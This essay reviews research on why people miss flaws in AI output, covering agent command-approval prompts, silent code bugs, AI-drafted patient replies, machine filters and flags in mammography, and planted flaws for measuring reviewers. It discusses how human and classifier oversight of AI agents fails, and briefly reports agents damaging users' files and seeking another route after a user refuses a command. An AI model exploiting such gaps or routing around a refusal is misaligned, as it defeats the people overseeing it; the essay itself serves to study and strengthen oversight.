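Some of the damage is on record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval. The alternative, for some users, was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. These reports don't establish that switching off prompts raises the risk, since 80 out of 290 is 28%, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions run without checks anyway. (The two samples aren't strictly comparable.)

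In 31 of the 290 reports, including at least six of the 80 with automatic approval, prompts did not give the user enough information. A prompt shows the text of a command, but not what the command will do to the files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Even a perfectly attentive user could not tell from that line what the code does. In such cases it is misleading to say that the user overlooked the flaw, because the prompt did not show it.

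*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions for AI agents, suggests that repeated approval could reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. The study also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. A user who catches a dangerous command may therefore soon have to catch a different version of it.

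### Bugs that pass the checks

Inattention explains much less in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent defects. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six short tasks: two with correct code from the agent, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Participants repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result.

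Two thirds of the tasks had a flaw, so flaws were too common for the low-prevalence effect to explain the misses. Participants repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, which doesn't fit a decline over the session either. In between, they had seen how their first solutions turned out, and some said this made them more suspicious.

The researchers traced what people did before they handed in the 71 programs:

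| What happened | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

At most six of the 43 failures look like simple neglect. In more than half of the 43, people checked the code, but in ways that could not have exposed the bug. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of the 12 people given this task fixed the defect.

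Only one of 12 people repaired a program that merged overlapping class times. The program used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also joined classes that ran back to back. People spent longer on this task than on the billing one (an average of 8.7 minutes against 6.1), so haste doesn't explain the difference. Because the results varied so much between bugs, the average of 39% depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose.

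Participants rarely knew they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks with an unrepaired defect (79%), and were only slightly more confident about the tasks they got right. Seeing their results after the first round did not make their confidence more accurate in the second. A team that asked reviewers to flag the changes they felt unsure about would therefore have heard about few of these bugs.

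Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point out of five higher in the task where they caught the defect.

People also spent more time on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Part of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect after finding it. But people who caught the defect also spent a larger part of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which suggests that some of the extra time went into reading and thinking. The study didn't assign people to work slowly or quickly, so it doesn't show whether slower review would catch more defects.

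More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects, as would be expected if people miss flaws because they lack expertise. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

When the agent failed visibly and the next task contained a silent defect, people repaired the defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they repaired it in one of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success undoes this.

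Fading alertness doesn't quite explain the numbers. When the silent defect came before the visible failure, people repaired 39% of the defects. If a failure made them alert and the alertness then faded, the rate should have risen above 39% and then dropped back towards it. Instead, it fell to 9%. Either a success straight after a failure reassures people more than an unbroken run of successes does, which is possible but odd, or much of the gap is due to chance. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and three more repairs would have raised it to 36%. The difference did remain after a correction for task difficulty. It deserves a larger test before anyone bases a review schedule on it.

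The tasks were also short exercises, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Reviewers of a payment system might try harder, but they would have far more code to read.

### Physicians and drafted messages

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 physicians 18 messages from primary care patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

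The four errors were about equally hard to catch. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each one. However, only 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited, which is seven to nine physicians per error. So for each error, between four and eight physicians changed something in the draft and still left the error in. A clinic that counts edits as a sign of careful review would give these doctors credit for catching something. (This may be related to the subsequent search miss, if correcting one thing made them overlook another, but the summaries don't say what the physicians edited.)

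*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, even though omissions ought to be the hardest errors to see. By contrast, AI models that check medical notes did much worse on omissions. The comparison for physicians is rough because the study included only four flawed drafts.

Rarity and fatigue are weak explanations for the misses, because 22% of the drafts contained flaws and 18 messages is not a long session for a doctor. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe to use. This over-trust could have caused the misses, or the high rating could have resulted from them, since a doctor who hasn't noticed any errors will naturally think the drafts are safe. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a second group who believed that a colleague had written the same drafts.

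### The same grade with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw work with four of the five answers right, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw work with only one right, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

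This design removes most other reasons for a miss. Each teacher judged only one exercise, so they had no time to get tired or to learn how common wrong grades were. They also had a list of which answers were right and wrong, so they only had to overrule the grade, not find the flaw. Because the labels were assigned at random, any reliable difference between the groups must come from the label.

When the given grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague chose final grades that were on average 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who saw the AI label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), and the study's headline figure of 22% comes from this adjusted difference. The unadjusted difference of 0.20 points is about 14%.

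When the given grade was too high, the label made no significant difference, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for grades that were too low. A test on all the teachers together did find that the label mattered more when the grade was too low.

The study found automation bias, but the effect was small. Teachers missed the fair grade by 1.59 points when the grade they were checking was labeled as an AI's, and between an eighth and a fifth of that error came from the label. The rest also occurred among teachers who were checking a colleague's grade. Some teachers may have hesitated to overrule any existing grade, disagreed about what was fair, or skimmed the survey, whose only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

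Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. This explanation is less certain, because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after entering their own grade, and they rated human graders as more able whether or not the grade was harsh, though by a smaller margin when it was. The effect was significant among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers but not among the others, although the differences between these groups were uncertain.

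Over-trust may account for more than a fifth of misses in code review. The teachers had the right answers in front of them, but a programmer has to find the bug, and one who trusts the agent may not look very hard. Automation bias would then work through inattention, which a study can't detect if it shows people the flaw.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos for errors. The researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. They were somewhat reluctant to object, but their bigger problem was telling correct ratings from wrong ones. Without that reluctance (a criterion of zero), they would still have missed nearly 30% of the errors, and they would have objected to nearly 30%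 of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those that were off by two, so part of the difficulty was that some errors were small.

### Do rarer AI errors escape more often?

None of these studies tests whether people miss a larger share of an AI system's flaws as the system gets better. To test this, researchers would have to vary the AI's error rate and keep everything else the same. No such experiment with code, commands or written text has turned up.

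In the closest study, *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), 208 people searched 120 cloudy images for a letter T among shapes like an L. A simulated AI system drew a box around anything it identified as a T. Its output was correct for 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. Every group saw a T in 60% of the images, so the frequency of AI errors varied independently of the frequency of targets. Participants received no feedback.

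Some images had no T, but the system had drawn a box around an L. To catch this error, people only had to look inside the box, which takes a second. Nearly everyone did so when the system was often wrong, but people caught significantly fewer of these errors when it was right 95% of the time than when it was right half the time. The low-prevalence effect would predict this result for AI review.

But each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind, so the result is based on about 70 judgements. A follow-up experiment with 587 people compared systems that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. People again tended to catch fewer errors when the system was more accurate, but the trend was not statistically significant. The follow-up did not include the 95% level, where the drop had been clearest, so it neither confirms nor refutes the first result.

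People had trouble catching errors of omission at every level. When the system failed to mark a T, they found it less than 70% of the time, whereas people who searched without AI found about 74% of the Ts. Those using the system seem to have taken a missing box to mean that there was nothing to find.

People's beliefs about the system may matter as much as its real error rate. When the system was right only half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy handled 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for people who judged it accurately. Matzen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first group relied too heavily on the boxes. But people who failed to notice the errors could equally have come away with too high an opinion of the system.

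Other experiments vary how common something other than AI errors is, or hold the AI's error rate fixed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer positive cases when these were more common, but the cases were not AI errors. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people who used AI advice to match faces shifted their answers when mismatched pairs were rare. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) judged AI answers, but about 30% of the answers were wrong in every condition.

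In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more figures in a financial brief when told that errors were more common. This is not direct evidence about people, who usually don't know the error rate and can get bored.

Researchers could easily adapt Anthropic's design. They could show half of the testers several dangerous commands early on and the other half none, then compare how many in each group refuse one final command shown at a randomly chosen point. If rarity matters, testers who have already seen dangerous commands should refuse more often after the same number of prompts. A study with about as many testers as Anthropic hired could detect a rise from 13.6% to 20%.

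The table compares the studies in which researchers knew where the flaws were.

| Study | Share of items with a flaw | Length of session | Kind of flaw | Detection | What the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | Varied; over 50 prompts for some | Clearly dangerous command | 13.6% | No single cause; rarity and time on task rise together |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Four of six tasks, two with silent defects | Six short tasks | Bug that passes the checks | 39% of silent defects repaired | Rules out rarity; shows at which step checking failed |
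| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | 18 messages | Factual error or harmful omission | About one third | No single cause; rarity and fatigue unlikely |
| Goulas and colleagues | Every item | One item | Grade three points too low or too high | No catch rate; low grades left 1.39 points from fair (colleague) or 1.59 (AI) | Automation bias, apart from failure to notice |
| *EduPanel* | About a quarter | 1,272 ratings across all experts | Rating wrong by two to four points | 44%, with 10% false alarms | Ability to tell good from bad, apart from reluctance to object |
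| Matzen and colleagues, first test of error rates | 5% to 50%, by group | 120 images | Box around the wrong letter, or no box | Nearly all wrong boxes when errors were common, fewer when rare; under 70% of unmarked targets | Rarity of AI errors, in letter search only |

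## How machine flags and filters change what reviewers find

People miss many flaws in AI output, while a classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so having a machine check the output first is appealing. A filter determines which items people see or how carefully they read them, which changes how common flaws are among the items they review. Flags change where reviewers look by marking suspicious places within an item, such as a line of code or a spot on an X-ray. Many products use both.

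Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where AI helps radiologists read X-rays. Only one of the experiments below involved code, and none involved text written by AI.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them contain a flaw. A filter flags 90% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones.

| Pile | Flawed items | Sound items | Total | Prevalence |
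|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 | 0.11% |

In the flagged pile, one item in 12 has a flaw, compared with one in 892 in the rest. The ten flaws the filter misses are therefore in the pile where people are least likely to find them. Few laboratory studies have tested a prevalence below 1%, so nobody knows exactly how often people would miss such rare flaws.

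The filter can still be well worth having. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad and sets the best criterion for each pile catches 28 of the 100 flaws without a filter. With one, the same reviewer catches about 55 of the 90 flaws in the flagged pile and probably at most one of the ten in the rest. The filter roughly doubles total detection, although the flaws it fails to flag become almost impossible to find.

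This calculation assumes that the filter's misses are no harder for people to spot than other flaws. That may be too optimistic for AI output, since Anthropic's testers did even worse on the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 460,000 women screened in Germany between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each exam, and software tagged 57% as normal. Radiologists saw the tag if they chose to use a special viewer. When at least one of the two used it, screening found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women whose exams were tagged normal (0.013%) and 1,659 among the 105,848 women whose exams were not (1.6%).

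Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams the software tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. They may also have missed more of the cancers in the tagged exams. In exams the software classified as normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 when neither used the viewer and 1.3 when at least one did. A tag that makes people search less would produce this gap. But the comparison includes only 45 cancers, and radiologists decided for each exam whether to use the viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed.

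Any such loss was small compared with the gains. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, after correction for which exams they chose to read in the viewer. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer exams to read.

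A Swedish trial called MASAI provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one read the rest, whereas standard screening used two for every exam. This filter is gentler because it removes the second reading from low-risk exams, but a radiologist still reads every exam.

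Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports the trial's results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard screening, with the same false-alarm rate. The number of readings fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance. Because the software also marked suspicious places in the images, the trial can't separate the effects of the filter and the flags.

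Pooled results for filters are less impressive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that filtering left the number of detected cancers almost unchanged and cut recalls by 11%. Detection held steady partly because each study had set its filter to preserve it.

### Testing reviewers on sets with too many flaws

A filter makes flaws more common among the items it flags. Tests often have a similar effect, because researchers use enriched sets, in which flaws are much more common than in normal work, to avoid showing people thousands of sound items.

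*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) uses 758 mammograms from ordinary screening between 2010 and 2013, half of them from women with cancer. It compares the original radiologists' decisions with those of three radiologists who read the same mammograms as a test, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. An exam counted as flagged if either of its two readers flagged it. The last two columns follow from the hit and false-alarm rates.

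| Who read the exams | Exams flagged | Cancers caught | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in ordinary screening | 34% | 64% | 4% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Radiologists in the test, without AI | 59% | 84% | 33% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Radiologists in the test, with AI | 46% | 78% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The radiologists in the test caught many more cancers than the original radiologists because they were much more willing to flag an exam. Nobody had told them how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and Strand's team think they gradually noticed. They were worse at distinguishing exams with cancer from those without, possibly because they were different people, or because the test left out earlier images and patient histories, which the original radiologists could consult.

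AI support seems to have made things worse, since the share of cancers caught fell from 84% to 78%. But d′ rose, and the criterion moved back towards its level in ordinary screening. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist at work, and the AI drew the readers towards it. After seeing the AI's verdict, they withdrew 168 flags and added only six. About a third of the withdrawn flags were on exams with cancer. (Practice may explain part of the change, because the session with AI always came second.)

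An enriched test can therefore make reviewers look more watchful than they are at work, here by 20 percentage points, and can make a useful tool look harmful. Radiologists in ordinary screening already use a criterion close to the AI's, so the same tool might not make them any stricter there. In the MASAI trial, which used different software, radiologists caught more cancers with AI than without it.

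The same problem affects most tests of people who review AI output. More than a fifth of the items were flawed in the tests with teaching-video ratings and drafted replies to patients, so the experts and physicians might do worse in a job where errors are rare. A test with realistic prevalence would avoid this problem, but at a prevalence of 1%, a researcher who wants 100 flawed items needs 10,000 items. It is easier to report false alarms along with the hit rate, which at least shows when reviewers have become readier to object.

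### Warnings and all-clears

The wording of a machine's message can also change how hard people search. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran four experiments in which a total of 152 volunteers without medical training looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A message beside the image gave the verdict of a simulated AI system. The system flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without.

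| Experiment | Message on suspect images | Message on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Volunteers missed the fewest cancers in the first experiment, and false alarms were about equally common in all four experiments. Volunteers missed more cancers when every image carried a message. An explicit all-clear probably gives people a reason to stop searching that an image without a message does not.

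Volunteers generally missed more of the cancers that the system had failed to flag. Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some of it is reasonable. Cancer was present in 18% of the images with an alert and 5% of those without, so the alerts worked like a filter. The volunteers demanded more evidence of cancer when there was no alert, as a sensible person would.

The advantage of "present" over "likely" is less certain than the harm from an all-clear. The choice of wording made no significant difference to misses overall, and in the second experiment volunteers missed more cancers with an alert than without one, which Patterson and Kunar can't explain. The experiments had no group that worked without any messages, so they can't show whether the system helped.

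If the result carries over to code, a review tool that posts "no issues found" on a change could do more harm than one that posts nothing. A company could test this by hiding that message on a random half of its changes and comparing how many bugs reviewers find. Posting nothing may also do some harm, since people in Matzen and colleagues' letter search seemed to be reassured when no box appeared.

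### Where flags direct attention

Code reviewers who start from a machine's comments tend to focus on the code near those comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, such as duplicated code and wrong logic. Developers started from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves but told developers a machine had produced it. Each condition had 24 reviews.

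GPT-4's reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews seem to have found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 missed. If they had found half of those, they would have reached about 71%.

Those problems may have been harder, but the developers also searched less widely, commenting on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. The developers who had the machine's review reported more problems in total (11.8 per review against 7.7), but two outside developers rated GPT-4's extra findings as less serious on average than the planted problems (1.6 against 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3). The machine's review did not save time either, since the developers had to read its comments and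 check them against the code.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on serious problems. GPT-4's help could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted problem. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models. Developers who received the complete review usually reported every planted problem, so a better machine would probably raise the number they find. But their results would then depend mostly on what the machine had caught, and they might rarely find a serious bug that it missed.

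Flags may help more when people tend to stop searching after one find (satisfaction of search). Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, asked six radiologists to search CT scans of 277 patients with bowel cancer for tumours that had spread to the liver. When the radiologists had to report only suspected tumours of this kind, they caught 62.5% without AI marks and 66.8% with them, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the marks offset satisfaction of search by pointing to further tumours after the radiologist had found an obvious one.

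This explanation is possible, but the study didn't test it by comparing detection of the same tumour with and without another, obvious tumour in the scan. Yoon and colleagues rely instead on the finding that, without AI, radiologists caught more of the tumours (68.0%) when they had to report every abnormality in the liver, including harmless cysts. But the radiologists also raised false alarms on 17% of the harmless spots, up from 10%. The calculated d′ was no better in the broader task (about 1.4 against 1.6), so they may just have been readier to call a spot suspicious.

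When radiologists reported everything, the marks did not change the share of tumours they caught. The software's maker funded the study and employs one of its authors. Still, the result is a reason to test flags on AI output with several flaws, such as a long code change, where a flag further down might keep a reviewer looking after they find the first bug.

Evidence from routine screening also suggests that AI support can help someone working alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each exam. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly. This result is compatible with the code experiment, because flags show reviewers the flaws the machine has found but may make them miss some they would have found elsewhere. In the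 code experiment, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Running the machine after the human

One way to keep the benefits of machine flags without the drawbacks is to hide them until the reviewer has decided. Tufano and colleagues suggest this for code review. In earlier laboratory work by Kunar, people detected more cancers when they first looked without the machine's marks than when the marks were visible from the start. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also looked at each exam without marks first.

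Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used software to compare 25,104 chest X-rays, taken in 2018 and from 2021 to 2022, with the reports radiologists had already signed. The software flagged an apparent discrepancy in 5,289 cases (21%). A radiologist employed by the software company checked these and picked out 47 that seemed to contain an important missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, most of them lung nodules.

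The software could not have distracted the original radiologists, because it ran after they had finished. But it created another search for rare findings. Only about one in 150 alerts was a confirmed miss, and the company's radiologist spent an average of three seconds on each alert. These conditions favor the low-prevalence effect. Nobody rechecked the alerts that this radiologist dismissed, or the nearly 20,000 X-rays without an alert, so the true number of missed findings could be well above 35.

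Later screening studies had a better yield. In the German study, the viewer also showed an alert when a radiologist called an exam normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. This happened in 2,233 exams. Radiologists changed their minds in about half of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer when radiologists rejected the alert, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

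In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. Any exam that a radiologist or the AI flagged as suspicious went to a group discussion. Of the 115 cancers, 10 were flagged only by the AI. The AI also added 861 exams to the 1,403 that the group would otherwise have discussed, or 86 more discussions for each extra cancer.

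The radiologists caught 13 cancers the AI missed, including four of an aggressive type. If they had read only the exams the AI flagged, they would have missed more cancers than the AI added to the total. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which an extra reading by AI found more cancers but raised recalls by 11.3%.

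Showing the findings late also has a drawback, because people may stick to their first answer. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists recorded a verdict on each case before they saw the AI's. When they could then revise their verdicts, their hit rate rose only from 54.8% to 59.0%, although the AI's own hit rate was 80.6%.

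The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the more suspicious of the two verdicts had counted whenever the radiologist saw any abnormality. The hit rate would have been 83.9%, and false alarms would have risen from 16.4% to 18.5%. So the machine had flagged many of the cancers the radiologists missed, but they did not act on those flags. A fixed rule for disagreements, such as sending them to another reviewer, may therefore work better than asking the original reviewer to reconsider.

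Code review could adopt this order without much trouble by running the machine check after a reviewer approves a change but before anyone merges it. Using this order to approve an agent's commands would be harder, because users would have to judge each command before the machine could help, and they already have too many prompts to read.

The benefit also depends on whether people and the machine miss different flaws, as they did in Lehnen and colleagues' study. A model that checks its own code, or code from a closely related model, might repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. A team can find out whether its reviewers and the machine miss different flaws by having them review the same changes separately, then counting the flaws that only one of them caught.

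## Planted flaws, feedback and pay as remedies

Real threats are rare in airport screening, so many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. A team that reviews AI output could do much the same by planting a known bug in a code change, or a wrong dose in a drafted letter, and removing it after the review. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was a planted flaw of this kind, though each tester saw only one.

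*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take more training. But the fake threats also raise the number of threats screeners see, which might help them find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said the system made the job more engaging. These results are encouraging but hard to check, because the performance data are classified.

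### Two reasons to plant flaws

The first reason to plant flaws is to raise the prevalence of flaws among the outputs reviewers see. Suppose five of an AI system's 1,000 outputs contain a flaw, a prevalence of 0.5%. If the team adds 50 outputs with planted flaws, 55 of 1,050 are flawed, or 5.2%. Reviewers then review 5% more outputs and find flaws in up to about one output in 19, instead of one in 200.

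In the standard model, planted flaws make a large difference for a reviewer who has a d′ of 2.5, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and sets the best criterion for the prevalence they experience. Without planted flaws, this reviewer catches about one of the five real flaws and raises less than one false alarm. With them, the reviewer catches between two and three real flaws but raises about eight false alarms. The team therefore catches fewer than two additional real flaws, while doing 50 extra reviews and handling the additional false alarms.

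In theory, a reviewer who knows about the planted flaws and cares only about real harm shouldn't change their criterion, because missing a planted flaw hurts nobody and real flaws are as rare as before. The remedy therefore works only if reviewers respond to how often they see flaws, or have some other reason to catch the planted ones, such as the monthly standard at the airport.

The second reason is to measure the hit rate. If reviewers catch a share h of flaws, estimating that share to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

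n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / m²

planted flaws. For a hit rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 62. The five real flaws would leave a margin of about 35 points, even if somebody knew where all five were. A team that wants a separate estimate for each of ten reviewers needs 620 planted flaws. To find out reliably whether a hit rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, it needs nearly 300 before the suspected drop and as many after it.

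These two purposes conflict. Reviewers who meet a flaw in one of every 19 outputs are probably more watchful because of the planted ones, so their hit rate is a poor guide to how they would do without them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* recommends keeping two separate sets, one with realistic prevalence for measurement and one with more frequent targets for feedback. Realistic measurement is slow, though. If a team plants only five flaws per 1,000 outputs, prevalence stays near 1%, but reviewers must review 12,400 outputs before the team has its 62 results.

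### When planted flaws differ from real ones

If planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, the team will overestimate how many real flaws its reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted flaws and 50% of the real ones. The team will conclude that they catch 90%, and planting more flaws will only make that wrong estimate more precise. This could easily happen with code, because the simplest way to plant a bug is to change one symbol in a working program, whereas an agent's own bugs may come from a misunderstanding that affects all the code it wrote.

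Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted flaws. For example, if these always appear in short code changes, a reviewer can read the short changes closely and skim the rest. The measured hit rate will then be high, but planting will not have made flaws any more common in the outputs the reviewer skims.

A team can check for both problems by listing every real flaw found during or after review and calculating what share the reviewers caught. This share overestimates the true hit rate, because some missed flaws are never found. If it is still well below the hit rate on planted flaws, the planted flaws are too easy.

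Planted flaws also seem to help people find only things that resemble them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes 2007 experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues mixed common targets with rare ones. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But when a water bottle appeared in 44% of the pictures, people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%.

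Becker and colleagues tested this more systematically. In one of their experiments, 160 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs, with each target in 10% of the ordinary displays. They mixed in 50 probe trials, extra displays that always contained a target, and showed people the target after each one. When every probe contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other one. When 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other, people also got slightly better at finding the less frequent letter.

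The researchers tracked the eyes of another 32 students to find out why. These students found 68.0% of the targets without probes and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. With probes, the students looked in better places. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, and they looked first at letters that resembled the more frequent probe. They inspected about 17 of the 24 letters before giving up, with or without probes.

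If the same happens in code review, planting missing security checks will draw reviewers to the security code, and a wrong formula elsewhere will be no easier to find. It could become harder to find if reviewers' time is limited, although people did not get significantly worse at finding the never-probed letter. Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could plant enough examples to cover every kind of threat. However, they chose letters with nothing in common, and real flaws within a category may be more alike. In the baggage experiment that inspired their work, the knives and guns in the extra pictures differed from those in the ordinary ones, and people still improved.

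### Bursts, probes and false alarms

Wolfe and colleagues ran that baggage experiment as part of their 2007 study, in which other remedies, such as making people wait before answering, had failed. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Ten times during the search, the researchers inserted a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and told the volunteers after each bag in the burst whether they had been right. The volunteers no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same. The bursts also added 40% to the work.

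Feedback on ordinary items can make the low-prevalence effect stronger, because it confirms that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues explain that feedback limited to the bursts has the opposite effect, since people use the bursts to judge how common targets are overall. Later studies of newly trained airport officers and cervical cancer screeners also found that a burst made them more willing to report a target. Their d′ rose too, which means they also got better at telling targets from non-targets. But Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst fades over a few dozen items, so the benefit of a single practice session on flawed outputs each morning would probably wear off before midday.

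Scattering the extra items through the work avoids this problem. Becker and colleagues compared the two methods with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. The students searched 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, and 50 added displays with feedback, which came either in one burst or one at a time. Detection improved about equally with both methods. Students also took slightly longer to answer "absent" (2.99 seconds on average, up from 2.76), and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

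In another experiment, with 81 students, probes without feedback helped about as much as probes with it, so the improvement seems to come mainly from encountering more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback because people missed about 30% of the probes without it, and an unnoticed probe can't make targets seem more common.

These results show almost no downside, but they come from a task in which false alarms are rare, since even someone eager to find a T will rarely mistake an L for one. Chen and Howe's study suggests that the downside is much greater when sound items look suspicious.

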